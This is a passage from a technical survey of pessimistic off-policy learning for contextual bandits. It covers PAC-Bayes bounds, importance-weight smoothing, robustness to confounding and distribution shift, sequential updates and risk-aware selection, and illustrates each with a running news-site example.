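Here R̂ is a pessimistic estimate of risk. Other estimates need extra terms for variance or bias. If Q always uses one rule, and P gave that rule probability pᵢ, the divergence is ln(1/pᵢ), as in the unequal union bound. The bound is valid even if the prior P doesn't describe anyone's beliefs correctly, though a poor prior makes it loose.

Researchers usually choose a P that reproduces the behaviour policy π0, so training penalises departures from π0. The news site has only one context, so the rules are "always A", "always B" and "always C", and P gives them probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. The divergence from P is zero for π0, 0.11 for "always A", 0.56 for an equal mixture of A and B, 2.4 for "always B" and 4.6 for "always C". With λ = 1/√n, each unit of divergence lowers the guaranteed value by 0.032 clicks per visit after 1,000 visits,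 and by 0.003 after 100,000.

### Penalising distance from the old parameters

London and Sandler turned this price into a simple training penalty. In their policies, the parameters follow a normal distribution centred on a vector μ, and the prior is a normal distribution centred on π0's parameters, μ0. If both have variance σ0² in every direction, then

KL(Q‖P) = ‖μ − μ0‖² / ( 2σ0² )

Training therefore minimises the clipped IPS estimate of risk plus a constant times ‖μ − μ0‖². Ordinary regularisation penalises ‖μ‖² instead, which pulls the policy towards choosing actions uniformly at random.

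London and Sandler compared the two penalties on image classification. They trained π0 on 1,000 labelled images and let it assign one label to each of the remaining training images. The log recorded only whether that label was correct. The table shows the share of test images labelled correctly, averaged over ten runs.

| Training method | Fashion-MNIST (10 labels) | CIFAR-100 (100 labels) |
|---|---|---|
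| None (π0) | 0.512 | 0.377 |
| IPS, ordinary penalty | 0.778 | 0.348 |
| POEM | 0.806 | 0.334 |
| IPS, distance from π0 | 0.796 | 0.555 |
| Log-likelihood, distance from π0 | 0.798 | 0.614 |

The last method replaces each probability π in the IPS estimate with ln π. This makes the objective convex, so gradient descent can find its global optimum. On Fashion-MNIST, neither distance-penalised method differed significantly from POEM, but POEM took 25 per cent longer to train than the IPS version. On CIFAR-100, POEM and ordinary IPS both produced policies worse than π0, while the new penalty led to large improvements.

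Every method started with all its parameters at zero, so the distance penalty had a much better reference point on CIFAR-100. This advantage doesn't require access to π0's parameters. When London and Sandler estimated μ0 from the logged actions, ignoring the rewards, the two CIFAR-100 results were 0.546 and 0.614. But the penalty does require a reasonable π0, since ordinary regularisation gave better results when π0 was worse than random choice.

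Like POEM's policies, these have no certificate, because London and Sandler tuned the strength of the penalty by cross-validation.

### Training on the bound itself

Sakhi, Alquier and Chopin removed the tuning step by minimising the PAC-Bayes bound itself. Their procedure finds the policy with the lowest guaranteed risk and deploys it if that guaranteed risk is below the risk of π0. Otherwise, it keeps π0 running and collects more data.

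The rule needs no test set, because the bound holds for every Q at once, including the one that training selects. Thomas and colleagues' procedure set aside four-fifths of the trajectories for testing. When the guaranteed gain is small, a company should also allow for the error in its estimate of π0's risk, as with any certified switch.

The approach works only if the bound is tight enough. Sakhi, Alquier and Chopin first minimised a slightly tightened version of London and Sandler's bound on four datasets, with behaviour policies ranging from nearly uniform to strongly peaked. The guaranteed risk was higher than π0's risk in every case, so a company following the deployment rule would never have changed its policy. On some datasets, the bound did not guarantee any reward.

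They then tried two tighter bounds. One applies a theorem by Olivier Catoni to clipped IPS, and they proved it is never looser than the bound it replaces. It worked well when π0 was close to uniform but sometimes failed to certify an improvement when π0 was peaked.

The other bound adds 1/2 to each cost, which shifts the costs to between −1/2 and 1/2, and subtracts 1/2 from the final estimate. The largest squared cost falls from 1 to 1/4, which reduces the variance part of the bound. But some of the shifted costs are positive, so clipping can now make a policy look better than it is. The bound therefore adds half of a limit on the clipping bias, computed from π0's probabilities for all actions. With this shift, it certified an improvement over π0 in every setting.

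Such a certificate holds only if the prior, P, does not depend on the logged outcomes. The researchers trained π0 on a separate 5 per cent of the data, then used its parameters as the centre of P. A company that used the same log to adjust P and to compute the bound would lose the guarantee. The certificate also covers only the policy that draws new parameters on every visit. Always using the average parameters gives a different, deterministic policy, whose risk may be higher.

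The method also extends beyond linear scores. In their survey *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Bandit Problems*, Flynn, Reeb and colleagues (2022) trained randomised neural networks from logged data. These policies earned competitive rewards and had informative guarantees, but the bounds tested for online bandit algorithms were loose.

### Exponential smoothing

All the bounds so far rely on clipping, which can stop training from finding a better policy. *Exponential Smoothing for Off-Policy Learning* (Aouali, Brunel and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with 100 actions whose click rates fall steadily from 0.100 for action 1 to 0.001 for action 100. The behaviour policy takes action 50, with a click rate of 0.051, 95 per cent of the time and otherwise picks evenly among the other 99. A policy that always takes one of those 99 actions has a weight of 1,980 on the logged rounds where that action was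 taken.

With 50,000 rounds and a cap of M = 100, clipping reduces the average estimate for the best action from 0.100 to 0.005. The estimate for action 50 stays at 0.051, so training returns to what π0 was already doing. Aouali and colleagues instead raise π0's probability to a power α between 0 and 1:

R̂_α(π) = (1/n) Σᵢ cᵢ · π(aᵢ|xᵢ) / π0(aᵢ|xᵢ)^α

With α = 0.94, the weight of 1,980 falls to about 1,260, and the average estimate for the best action is 0.063, now higher than the average for action 50. This example covers only bias. Each rare action appears about 25 times in the log, so training also needs a bound to guard against the optimiser's curse.

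Their PAC-Bayes bound limits the error in both directions. With probability at least 1 − δ, every Q satisfies

|R(π_Q) − R̂_α(π_Q)| ≤ √( K₁ / (2n) ) + B + K₂ / (λn) + (λ/2) · V

K₁ and K₂ each equal the divergence plus logarithmic terms. The square-root term accounts for the randomness of the contexts, B for the bias that smoothing adds, and V for the size of the squared weights. With α = 1, B is zero and the estimate is plain, unclipped IPS, which the bound covers without assuming a maximum weight. In that case, half of the terms in V add up to the pseudo-loss of Wang and colleagues.

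Aouali and colleagues wanted a two-sided bound because a valid one-sided bound can be useless for choosing a policy. If costs are never positive, for example, an estimator that always returns zero gives a valid upper bound on every policy's risk but doesn't distinguish between policies. Bounding the error on both sides also yields the usual guarantee that the chosen policy's risk exceeds the best policy's by at most twice the best policy's margin. An upper bound alone is enough to certify a policy, however, and bounding the other side as well widens the margin.

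On four image datasets, their method earned higher rewards than the earlier PAC-Bayes methods except when π0 was uniform. An α of about 0.7 worked best when π0 was poor or average. When π0 was good, plain IPS with the PAC-Bayes penalty did about as well as any smoothed version, and much better than clipping. The penalty keeps the policy close to a good π0, which keeps the weights small and leaves less for smoothing to correct.

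### Why the estimate has to be linear

Logarithmic smoothing must be modified before it can be used with PAC-Bayes because its estimator is not linear in π. An estimator is linear in π if mixing two policies mixes their estimates in the same proportions. The PAC-Bayes proof averages over the rules that make up a policy. A policy's true risk equals the average risk of its rules, but its estimated risk equals the average of their estimates only if the estimator is linear. Otherwise, the proof bounds the average estimate of the rules, which differs from the estimate of the policy.

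Plain IPS, implicit exploration, exponential smoothing and clipping that sets a floor under π0's probabilities are all linear in π. Capping the ratio π/π0 and LS are both nonlinear because they transform π as well as π0.

Sakhi and colleagues derived the linear version of LS in their 2024 paper. A rule either takes the logged action or does not, so write dᵢ for 1 or 0. The LS term for that rule is

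ln( 1 − λ dᵢ cᵢ / π0(aᵢ|xᵢ) ) = dᵢ · ln( 1 − λ cᵢ / π0(aᵢ|xᵢ) )

because both sides are zero when dᵢ is zero. Averaging dᵢ over the rules in Q gives π_Q(aᵢ|xᵢ), so the estimate becomes

R̂_lin(π) = −( 1 / (λn) ) Σᵢ π(aᵢ|xᵢ) · ln( 1 − λ cᵢ / π0(aᵢ|xᵢ) )

The linear version is the same as LS for deterministic policies, but it gives randomised policies less credit. If a policy shows article C one time in ten, its weight on each logged click on C is 10. With λ = 0.032, each click counts as 8.7 under LS and 4.5 under the linear version.

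The proof of the bound extends the betting argument. Imagine a gambler who divides one unit of money among all the rules in proportion to P. On each rule θ she bets against its true risk, and her wealth from that bet grows to

W(θ) = Πᵢ ( 1 − λ dᵢ cᵢ / π0(aᵢ|xᵢ) ) / ( 1 − λR(θ) )

With full coverage, each bet has an expected final wealth of 1, so the gambler's total expected wealth is also 1. By Markov's inequality, her total wealth is at most 1/δ with probability at least 1 − δ. This event involves P but not Q, so the analyst can choose Q after seeing the log.

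A general inequality then connects the two distributions. Since the average of a logarithm is at most the logarithm of the average,

E_Q[ ln W − ln(Q/P) ] ≤ ln E_Q[ W · P/Q ] ≤ ln E_P[ W ]

The average of ln(Q/P) under Q is the divergence, and ln E_P[W] is at most ln(1/δ). The average of ln W over the rules in Q is therefore at most KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ). Writing out W and solving for the risk, as in the original LS proof, gives

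R(π_Q) ≤ ( 1 − e^(−λu) ) / λ, where u = R̂_lin(π_Q) + ( KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ) ) / (λn)

Sakhi and colleagues showed that this bound is tighter than the earlier PAC-Bayes bounds for clipping, exponential smoothing and implicit exploration. They note that a truncation method from Pierre Alquier's 2006 thesis leads to the same bound.

### Training on the news site's log

With a single context, the policy that minimises this bound has a simple formula. Let v̂(a) be the linear LS estimate of the value of always showing article a. Training then gives

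π(a) proportional to π0(a) · exp( λn · v̂(a) )

The table uses λ = 1/√n and δ = 0.05. The first row uses the site's actual log of 1,000 visits, and the other rows assume longer logs whose observed click rates match the true ones.

| Visits | Shows A | Shows B | Guaranteed value | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 83% | 17% | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| 10,000 | 5% | 95% | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| 100,000 | 0% | 100% | 0.55 | 0.58 |

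After 1,000 visits, training nearly doubles the share of B from π0's 9 per cent and almost eliminates C. A policy trained with IPS on the same log would have shown C on every visit. The trained policy is slightly better than π0, at 0.514 against 0.506, but the site can't certify this. With 10,000 visits the guaranteed value is 0.498, still just below π0's value, and with 100,000 it is well above it.

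The formula also quantifies the weakness that Buckman and colleagues found in penalties that don't shrink as the log grows. Many training methods subtract β · KL from the estimated value, with a fixed β chosen by the analyst, which is equivalent to replacing λn in the formula with 1/β. If the site kept β at 0.032, the correct strength for 1,000 visits, it would still show A on 44 per cent of visits even after learning the click rates exactly. A fixed penalty makes sense only if staying close to π0 is valuable in itself.

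For larger problems, the regret bound has the same two parts as the one for selection. With probability at least 1 − δ, the trained policy's regret against the best policy in the class, π*, with distribution Q*, is at most

λ · S_lin(π*) + 2 ( KL(Q*‖P) + ln(2/δ) ) / (λn)

where S_lin measures how poorly the log covers π*. Good coverage alone is therefore not enough for a useful guarantee. The best policy's parameters must also be reasonably close to the prior, or the log must be long enough to pay for the distance.

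### What 200 training runs found

Sakhi and colleagues tested the linear LS bound on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, EMNIST and NUS-WIDE, four image datasets with 10 to 81 labels each. As in the 2022 experiments, they trained the behaviour policy on 5 per cent of the training data and used it to log decisions on the rest, which was 57,000 to 153,700 images per dataset. They used ten random seeds for each of five versions of π0, from nearly uniform to peaked, giving 50 runs per dataset.

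They measured improvement as a share of the ideal, which is a reward on every visit:

( R(π0) − x ) / ( R(π0) + 1 )

Here x is either the guaranteed risk or the true risk of the trained policy. For example, if π0 earned a reward on half of all visits, an improvement of 20 per cent would mean earning one on 60 per cent. Sakhi and colleagues report these averages over the 200 runs:

| Estimator in the bound | Guaranteed improvement | True improvement |
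|---|---|---|
| Clipped IPS | 14.48% | 28.13% |
| Clipped IPS with shifted costs | 21.28% | 33.64% |
| Exponential smoothing | 7.78% | 29.44% |
| Implicit exploration | 24.74% | 36.70% |
| Linear LS | 26.31% | 36.76% |

The LS bound certified about 72 per cent of the improvement its policies achieved, compared with about half for clipped IPS and about a quarter for exponential smoothing. If π0 earned a reward on half of all visits, the LS averages would correspond to a guarantee of 63 rewards per 100 visits and an actual result of 68.

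A company that follows the deployment rule needs a guarantee above π0's value and gains nothing from a larger one. The gap between guaranteed and actual performance therefore matters only when the guarantee falls just short of π0's value, as it did for the news site at 10,000 visits, or when the company has to promise someone else a specific level of performance.

A tighter bound did not always produce a better policy. The guaranteed improvement for LS was 1.6 percentage points higher than for implicit exploration, but their true improvements were practically the same. Exponential smoothing had by far the weakest guarantee, yet it produced slightly better policies than clipped IPS. Its bound covers both overestimation and underestimation, which probably explains part of its looseness. Much of that looseness may also have been similar for all policies, so it would have had little effect on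 which one training selected.

The results don't show how much pessimism itself limited the improvement. The best policies achieved little more than a third of the ideal improvement, but the ideal requires a correct label on every image, and these policies used linear scores. The comparison also left out methods without a guarantee, such as POEM or plain IPS, so it doesn't show whether they would have found better policies on the same logs.

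The experiment tested 100 values of λ and divided δ among them, which adds about 4.6 to the divergence term, a small increase for logs of this length. *Logarithmic Smoothing For Adaptive Pac-bayesian Off-policy Learning* extends the method to several rounds of deployment, which the next section covers.

### Heavy-tailed rewards and large action sets

Clicks have a maximum reward of 1, but revenue can include a few enormous purchases. Together with large importance weights, these can make the variance of the weighted reward Y infinite. Behnamnia and colleagues (2025), in *Log-sum-exponential Estimator For Off-policy Evaluation And Learning*, address this case with an estimator that takes one logarithm of an average:

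V̂(π) = −(1/λ) · ln( (1/n) Σᵢ exp( −λYᵢ ) ), with λ > 0

A very large Yᵢ makes its exponential nearly zero, so increasing Yᵢ further has almost no effect. On the news site's log with λ = 0.032, the estimates are 0.50 for "always A", 0.51 for "always B" and 0.21 for "always C", compared with 0.70 for "always C" under IPS.

Their regret bound requires only that the average of Y^(1+ε) is finite for some ε between 0 and 1, and it shrinks in proportion to n^(−ε/(1+ε)). When ε = 1, meaning the second moment is finite, this is the usual 1/√n rate, and halving the bound takes four times as much data. When ε = 1/2, halving it takes eight times as much.

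The LS regret bound can achieve the same rate, so the rate alone doesn't favour the new estimator. The LS bound requires non-negative rewards but no upper limit on them. Its bias term λS_λ is at most λ^ε times the average of Y^(1+ε), so setting λ in proportion to n^(−1/(1+ε)) gives this rate. For both estimators, the analyst has to choose λ without knowing how heavy the tails are. The log-sum-exponential estimate is not linear in the policy, so the averaging step behind the linear LS bound doesn't apply to it directly.

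When the action set is very large, most actions appear in the log rarely or never. Sakhi and colleagues acknowledge that their method would perform poorly in this case and suggest using extra structure, as an estimator by Saito and Joachims does. For example, a site with 10,000 articles on 20 topics can replace the ratio of article probabilities with the ratio of topic probabilities, which is usually far smaller. The resulting estimate is unbiased only if an article affects clicks solely through its topic, and a bias that overstates a policy's clicks could invalidate the guarantee.

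### Safe changes to a ranking

Search engines and shops face an extreme case of this problem, since each action is an ordering of many items. Ten items have about 3.6 million orderings, so an importance weight for the whole list is rarely usable. In *Safe Deployment for Counterfactual Learning to Rank with Exposure-Based Risk Minimization*, Gupta, Oosterhuis and de Rijke (2023) instead base the weights on each item's exposure, which is the probability that a user looks at it given its position. A click counts more if the item had little exposure in the logged ranking. Every item that users sometimes see then has a finite weight, even if the old system always used the same order.

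Their training objective subtracts a penalty from the estimated value of a ranking policy. Let ρ(d) be item d's share of total exposure under the new policy and ρ0(d) its share under the logged one. The penalty is proportional to

√( D / N ), where D = Σ_d ρ(d)² / ρ0(d)

and N is the number of logged interactions. D equals 1 if the exposures are unchanged, and grows when items that users rarely saw move to prominent positions.

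In a list of three items, users might look at the top position every time, the middle position half the time and the bottom position a third of the time. Swapping the lower two items raises D from 1 to 1.08. Swapping the top and bottom items raises it to 1.97, because the log contains much less information about how the bottom item would do at the top. With few clicks, training therefore tends to make small changes near the bottom of the list. As N grows, the penalty shrinks and larger changes become possible.

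In simulations with little click data, ordinary IPS training learned rankings that were worse than the one already running, which is its main danger. The penalised method avoided this by staying close to the existing ranking. It also performed well with plenty of data, so its early caution did little lasting harm.

The 2025 thesis *Safe, Efficient, and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Ranking and Diffusion Models* extends the penalty to doubly robust estimates and to users who click on high-ranked items because they trust the system. These versions still depend on a model of user behaviour, and if that model is wrong, the exposure weights are wrong too and the penalty may not prevent a harmful change. The thesis therefore adds a method that removes any incentive to move an item too far from its place in a trusted ranking, regardless of the clicks. In simulations with deliberately misleading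 clicks, the doubly robust version could fall below the trusted ranking's performance, while the added method kept rankings safe.

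## What the guarantees assume, 2018–2026

The failure rate δ accounts only for random variation in the log. If the log records wrong probabilities, or visitors change after the site collects it, a bound can fail at a rate far above δ. Even a valid bound may be on the wrong quantity, because it applies to the average outcome and not to the worst ones.

### Wrong probabilities in the log

Suppose the news site's software records a probability of 0.01 for article C, but a fault makes it show C on 2 per cent of visits, at the expense of A. Each click on C still counts 100 times, and the log contains twice as many as it should. The IPS estimate for "always C" therefore settles at

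(0.02 / 0.01) × 0.40 = 0.80

however long the log becomes. The true value is 0.40.

Pessimism delays this mistake but doesn't prevent it. Suppose the observed frequencies match the true ones and the site selects by logarithmic smoothing (LS) with λ = 1/√n and δ = 0.05. After 1,000 visits it picks B, whose lower bound is 0.37, compared with 0.23 for C. After 100,000 visits it picks C, with a supposedly guaranteed value of 0.68. The extra data have shrunk the margin for chance, which was the only protection against the error.

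This fault is easy to detect because the importance weights for "always C" average 2 instead of 1. The self-normalised estimator corrects for this and returns 0.40.

Neither remedy works when the errors cancel out across visitors. Suppose editors override the system so that local readers, who are half the audience, see C with probability 0.018 and everyone else with probability 0.002. The log records 0.01 for all of them. Local readers click on C 70 per cent of the time and others 10 per cent, so "always C" is still worth 0.40. The weights now average 1, yet both estimators converge to 0.64, above B's 0.58. If the log shows which readers are local, the site can estimate the true probabilities for each group. If it doesn't, no analysis of the log can reveal the problem.

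### Hidden confounding

A hidden confounder is a variable that affects both the logged action and the outcome but is missing from the log. Hidden confounders are a constant risk in medical records because doctors don't always write down their reasons for choosing a treatment. The Women's Health Initiative studied hormone replacement therapy in an observational study and a randomised trial at the same time. The observational data suggested that the therapy reduced coronary heart disease by 40 to 50 per cent. But the researchers had to stop the trial's hormone arm early because heart disease was more common in it. One explanation is that women who chose the therapy also tended to exercise and eat well.

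Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement*, replace the single importance weight with a range. Let p be the probability of the logged action given the recorded context, and p* its true probability given the hidden factors as well. They assume that the odds differ by at most a factor Γ:

1/Γ ≤ [ p* / (1 − p*) ] / [ p / (1 − p) ] ≤ Γ

With Γ = 1 there is no hidden confounding. For larger Γ, the inverse probability 1/p* can lie anywhere between

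1 + (1/p − 1)/Γ and 1 + Γ(1/p − 1)

For article C, p is 0.01, so Γ = 2 allows any weight from 50.5 to 199. The worst case gives the smallest weight to every showing of C that got a click and the largest to every showing that didn't. Kallus and Zhou divide by the sum of the weights for each action, so multiplying all of an action's weights by the same factor doesn't change the estimate.

In the example with local readers, readers clicked on C in 64 per cent of its logged showings. With Γ = 2, the value of "always C" could be anything from 0.31 to 0.88. This range contains the true value of 0.40, but even an infinitely long log would not narrow the range.

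Their method then picks the policy with the largest worst-case gain over a baseline, such as the current standard of care. With "always A" as the baseline, C's worst-case gain is about −0.23, so the site correctly rejects it. But the site also rejects B, whose worst-case gain is about −0.25, even though B is better than A. B's guaranteed gain disappears once Γ exceeds about 1.17, so protecting against even mild confounding can rule out every change.

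The baseline affects which policy is best only when there is confounding. The candidate's gain is zero by definition wherever it makes the same choice as the baseline, so uncertainty about those cases cancels out. For this reason, *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) treats maximising the worst-case value and maximising the worst-case gain as separate goals. The odds-ratio model remains in use, for example in *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025).

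Kallus and Zhou prove that, with high probability, the chosen policy is no worse than the baseline, apart from an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. This holds only if Γ is large enough, and no one can check this from the log. To choose Γ, they suggest judging whether the hidden factor could change the odds of treatment as much as a known factor, such as age, does. They also offer a less cautious version for cases where only a few patients received unusual treatment, which limits the total distortion across all records.

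They tested the method on the hormone data, training on 48,458 women from the observational study and evaluating on 13,594 from the trial. The outcome was blood pressure plus an artificial bonus for treatment, which they varied to represent the therapy's other benefits. Methods that ignored confounding produced policies that did worse than treating no one, while the robust method found improvements for a range of bonuses. Because the bonus was artificial, the results test the method but are not evidence about whom to treat.

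### When the future differs from the log

A log from last year's visitors may say little about next year's, or about readers in another country. Blanchet, Si and colleagues (2020), in *Distributional Robust Batch Contextual Bandits*, judge each policy by its value in the worst environment near the one that produced the log. An environment is a joint distribution of contexts and rewards, so it can differ in who visits and in how they respond. "Near" means a Kullback–Leibler divergence of at most η from the old environment P₀:

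V_η(π) = the lowest average reward of π over all P with KL(P‖P₀) ≤ η

Searching over all such environments directly is impossible, but the problem has an equivalent form with a single unknown number α:

V_η(π) = max over α ≥ 0 of { −α · ln E[ exp(−r/α) ] − αη }

Here r is the reward under π in the old environment, so importance weights can estimate the average from the log. The worst environment multiplies the probability of each visit by a factor proportional to exp(−r/α), so visits with low rewards become more common.

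A radius of η = 0.02 corresponds to a group growing from 50 to 60 per cent of visitors. The table applies this radius to the news site's original log of 1,000 visits, in which, by chance, C did better than its true average.

| Score | Always A | Always B | Always C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPS estimate | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.70 | C |
| Worst nearby environment | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.61 | C |
| LS lower bound | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.19 | B |
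| LS bound, then worst environment | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.11 | B |

C still has the highest robust score, because the score allows for a changed environment but not for sampling error. Blanchet and colleagues maximise an estimate of V_η, and their regret guarantee requires π0 to take every action with at least some minimum probability. Their method is pessimistic about changes in the environment but greedy, in the earlier sense, about sampling error. The same is true of Kallus and Zhou's objective, which has no penalty for a small sample.

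With more data, the LS bound for B rises towards 0.58, but the allowance for a changed environment stays at about 0.10. The adversary behind the variance penalty described earlier can also reweight the log, but it represents sampling error, so its permitted distance shrinks in proportion to 1/n. More old data cannot rule out the real change that η represents.

A click is a reward of 0 or 1, so the worst-case click rate always rises with the ordinary one. The choice of η therefore never changes which policy has the highest robust value, only the click rate the site can guarantee. With rewards such as revenue, it can also change which policy is chosen. In a simulation with three actions, 5,000 logged rounds and η = 0.2, Blanchet and colleagues found that the robust policy took the action with the most variable reward less often and the one with the least variable reward more often.

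An η of 0.2 would reduce the value the site can promise for B from 0.58 to 0.27, even with unlimited data. Blanchet and colleagues suggest two ways of choosing the radius. A company with data from several places can measure how much they differ, as the researchers did with turnout in Michigan cities. Otherwise, it can treat the lost value as an insurance premium and choose the largest η for which that loss is acceptable. Neither approach covers a kind of visitor who never appears in the log, because the divergence would then be infinite.

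### Policies that collect their own data

Most of the earlier bounds assume that one fixed policy collected the log. In practice, companies train a policy, deploy it, add its data to the log and train again. The rounds are then not independent, since earlier clicks determine which articles later visitors see. The LS proof fails where it multiplies the expectations of separate rounds.

*Sequential Off-Policy Learning with Logarithmic Smoothing*, by Haddouche and Sakhi, fixes this step with Ville's inequality. Each weight uses the probability under the policy that was running at the time, so every round is still a fair bet given the earlier rounds. With λ fixed, the PAC-Bayes bound holds simultaneously after every deployment, with a single failure probability δ. In the repeated improvement procedure of 2015, the chance of an error could grow with each round.

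At each step, the basic algorithm minimises the linear LS estimate plus the divergence penalty on all the data so far. After N visits, its regret is of order 1/√N if every deployed policy takes the best action with some minimum probability. As with a single log, the rate does not improve even if every deployed policy is already optimal.

Their improved algorithm estimates the difference between the new policy's risk and the average risk of the policies that collected the data. A logged cost c with weight w contributes (w − 1)c to this difference. If the new policy is the same as the old one, w is 1 and the contribution is exactly zero, with no noise. Putting the difference into the LS formula gives

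1 − λ(w − 1)c = (1 + λc) · ( 1 − λwc / (1 + λc) )

The factor 1 + λc is the same for every candidate, so training can omit it. The objective therefore changes only slightly, with λc/π_j becoming λc/(π_j(1 + λc)), where π_j is the probability of the logged action under the policy that took it.

With m visits per deployment, the regret after k deployments is at most of order 1/(√m · k^α), for any chosen α below 1. The basic algorithm's rate corresponds to α = 1/2. The faster rate also requires a clear gap between the best action and the others in enough contexts. Its constants are so large that for the news site, with 1,000 visits between updates, α = 0.9 and B always shown at least 9 per cent of the time, the bound falls below 1 only after about 170,000 updates.

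The practical gains appeared much sooner. Haddouche and Sakhi started from a uniformly random policy and varied the number of updates while keeping the total number of interactions fixed. The correct label earned a reward with probability 0.8 and any other label with probability 0.2. The table shows the average reward of the final policy.

| Updates | MNIST, basic | MNIST, improved | CIFAR-100, basic | CIFAR-100, improved |
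|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.674 | 0.678 | 0.197 | 0.207 |
| 5 | 0.758 | 0.766 | 0.344 | 0.380 |
| 10 | 0.782 | 0.791 | 0.406 | 0.455 |
| 100 | 0.781 | 0.789 | 0.508 | 0.558 |

On CIFAR-100, which has 100 labels, a policy trained once on the random log was no better than random choice, which earns 0.206. With 100 updates, the improved algorithm earned 0.558. Some of this gain may come from a weaker penalty for leaving the starting policy rather than from better data, because the researchers set λ to 1/√m, so more frequent updates also meant a larger λ and a weaker penalty.

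They also compared their algorithms with an earlier sequential version of counterfactual risk minimisation, which trains only on the latest batch. That version was too cautious in the early rounds, when batches were small, and earned less reward on all four datasets.

### Updating after every visit

*Fast Best-in-Class Regret for Contextual Bandits*, by Girard, Bibaut and colleagues, presents online pessimistic policy learning, an algorithm that retrains the policy after every visit. It estimates the difference in value between a new policy and the policies already deployed. It caps each weight and adds a penalty that grows with the average of (w − 1)² for the capped weights. The cap rises slowly as the log grows, so the bias from capping fades.

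Because this system learns while it serves visitors, the researchers count its total regret over all T visits. The usual guarantee is of order √T. Theirs is better if policies that perform almost as well as the best one also choose almost the same actions:

Var[ π*(a|x) / π(a|x) ] ≤ constant × ( R(π) − R(π*) )^β

where the actions come from π. For policy classes with finitely many parameters, total regret is of order T^((1−β)/(2−β)) when β is below 1, and of order (ln T)² when β is 1. Going from 10,000 to a million visits multiplies √T by 10. It multiplies T^(1/3), the rate for β = 1/2, by 4.6, and (ln T)² by only 2.25.

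In one simulation, the algorithm had to find a reward of 50 that was available in only about a tenth of contexts, while a safe action always gave 1.2. It did much better than two standard algorithms that assume rewards are linear in the context. On a public collection of classification datasets, it tended to beat other policy-based methods as the problems became more complex. However, the theory assumes that the algorithm finds the exact minimum of its objective after each visit. This minimization is generally non-convex, and Girard and colleagues leave open whether practical approximations keep the fast rate.

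### Does a pessimistic system stop exploring?

Choosing by a worst-case bound can keep a site on the worse policy. Suppose the news site chooses by the empirical Bernstein bound after 1,000 visits and then always shows A. It learns nothing more about B. If it pools all its data and counts unseen actions as earning no clicks, its estimate for "always B" falls from 0.60 after 1,000 visits to 0.06 after 10,000. Meanwhile, the lower bound for A rises towards 0.50, so the site becomes more confident in the worse article and loses 0.08 clicks per visit.

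Both sequential methods exclude this trap by assumption. Haddouche and Sakhi require every policy in the class to give the best action a minimum probability. Girard and colleagues' theorem has no such requirement, but its variance condition has a similar effect. The condition fails if π can approach a policy that never takes an action π* sometimes takes, because the variance of the ratio π*/π then has no finite bound. Girard and colleagues note that policies used in practice always keep some randomness, for example by giving every action a minimum probability.

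The exploration therefore comes from the policy class, not the pessimistic objective. A site that doesn't know which action is best has to set the floor for all of them. With three articles and a floor of 1 per cent, the site loses about 0.003 clicks per visit once it has found B. With 20 articles, the same floor sends 19 per cent of visits to articles other than the best one, and with 100, every article must get exactly 1 per cent of visits. *Sequential Off-Policy Learning with Logarithmic Smoothing* leaves open whether a pessimistic algorithm can work without this requirement.

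A company can also separate serving visitors from gathering data, as Yahoo! did when it showed random articles to some of its visitors. The pessimistic policy then serves most people, while a small experiment gathers data on the actions the policy avoids. This limits the losses from exploration, but it is suitable only where trying an uncertain action on a few people is acceptable.

### Rare severe outcomes

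A policy with a good bound on its average outcome can still give some people very bad outcomes. Suppose a clinic scores outcomes from 0 to 1. One treatment policy gives every patient 0.70, while another gives 0.75 to 96 per cent of patients and 0 to the rest, for an average of 0.72. With enough data, any rule based on the average picks the second policy. Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) averages only the worst outcomes. For the worst 5 per cent of patients, it is 0.70 under the first policy and 0.15 under the second.

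Wan, Li and Wu (2026), in *Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits*, bound the whole distribution of outcomes. Let F(t) be the share of outcomes at or below t when π is running. Importance weighting estimates it from the log:

F̂(t) = (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢ · 1{ rᵢ ≤ t }

where the indicator is 1 if the logged reward is at most t and 0 otherwise. They cap the estimate at 1 and compute a margin B(π) such that, with probability at least 1 − δ, F̂ is within B(π) of F at every t and for every policy in the class.

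This margin then applies to any measure of risk that changes little when the distribution changes little. If moving F by at most b moves the measure by at most L · b, the rule selects the policy with the highest

measure computed from F̂ − L · B(π)

The regret argument used for averages applies unchanged to general risk measures and bounds the regret by 2L · B(π*). If the log covers the best policy, this bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, up to logarithmic factors, as it does for the average. Wan and colleagues conclude that general risk measures carry "no additional statistical cost".

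That is true of the rate but not of the amount of data needed. For rewards between 0 and 1, L is 1 for the average and 20 for the CVaR of the worst 5 per cent. Since the margin falls with the square root of n, the CVaR needs about 400 times as much data to reach the same precision. Suppose the news site replaced clicks with a graded score from 0 to 1. Even for "always A", the best-covered policy, the general form of the bound would guarantee nothing about the worst 5 per cent of scores until the log held about 670,000 visits.

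Wan and colleagues define CVaR as the average of the highest values, which is cautious when the values are losses. Their rule maximises CVaR, so applying this definition to rewards would favour policies with the highest best-case rewards. A cautious user has to average the lowest rewards instead. The same theory covers this version, with the same L.

Their method also handles policies that π0 covers only partly. For contexts where π0 never takes the policy's action, the method assumes the lowest possible reward and adds the share of such contexts to the margin. The method of Jin, Ren and colleagues gives partly covered policies an infinite penalty. The main text of the 2026 paper reports no experiments, so it doesn't show how often these margins lead to good choices.

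### Predicting a single outcome

A patient may care more about her own outcome than about averages or distributions. *PAC Off-Policy Prediction of Contextual Bandits* (Wan, Li and Wu, 2025) constructs an interval for the next outcome under a new policy, given the patient's recorded features. With probability at least 1 − δ over the logs, the intervals miss at most a share ε of future outcomes.

The procedure first turns the log into a sample from the new policy. It keeps each record with probability w/w_max, where w is the record's importance weight and w_max is the largest weight. The kept records have the same distribution as if the new policy had been running. The procedure uses one part of them to train a model that predicts a low and a high quantile of the outcome for each context. It uses the other part to measure how often outcomes fall outside the interval between these quantiles,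 and widens the intervals until few enough do.

This process may discard most of the log, since it keeps only n/w_max records on average. For "always C", the news site would keep about 10 of its 1,000 visits. With ε = δ = 0.05, the procedure needs at least 59 records to set the width, and with fewer the interval is infinite.

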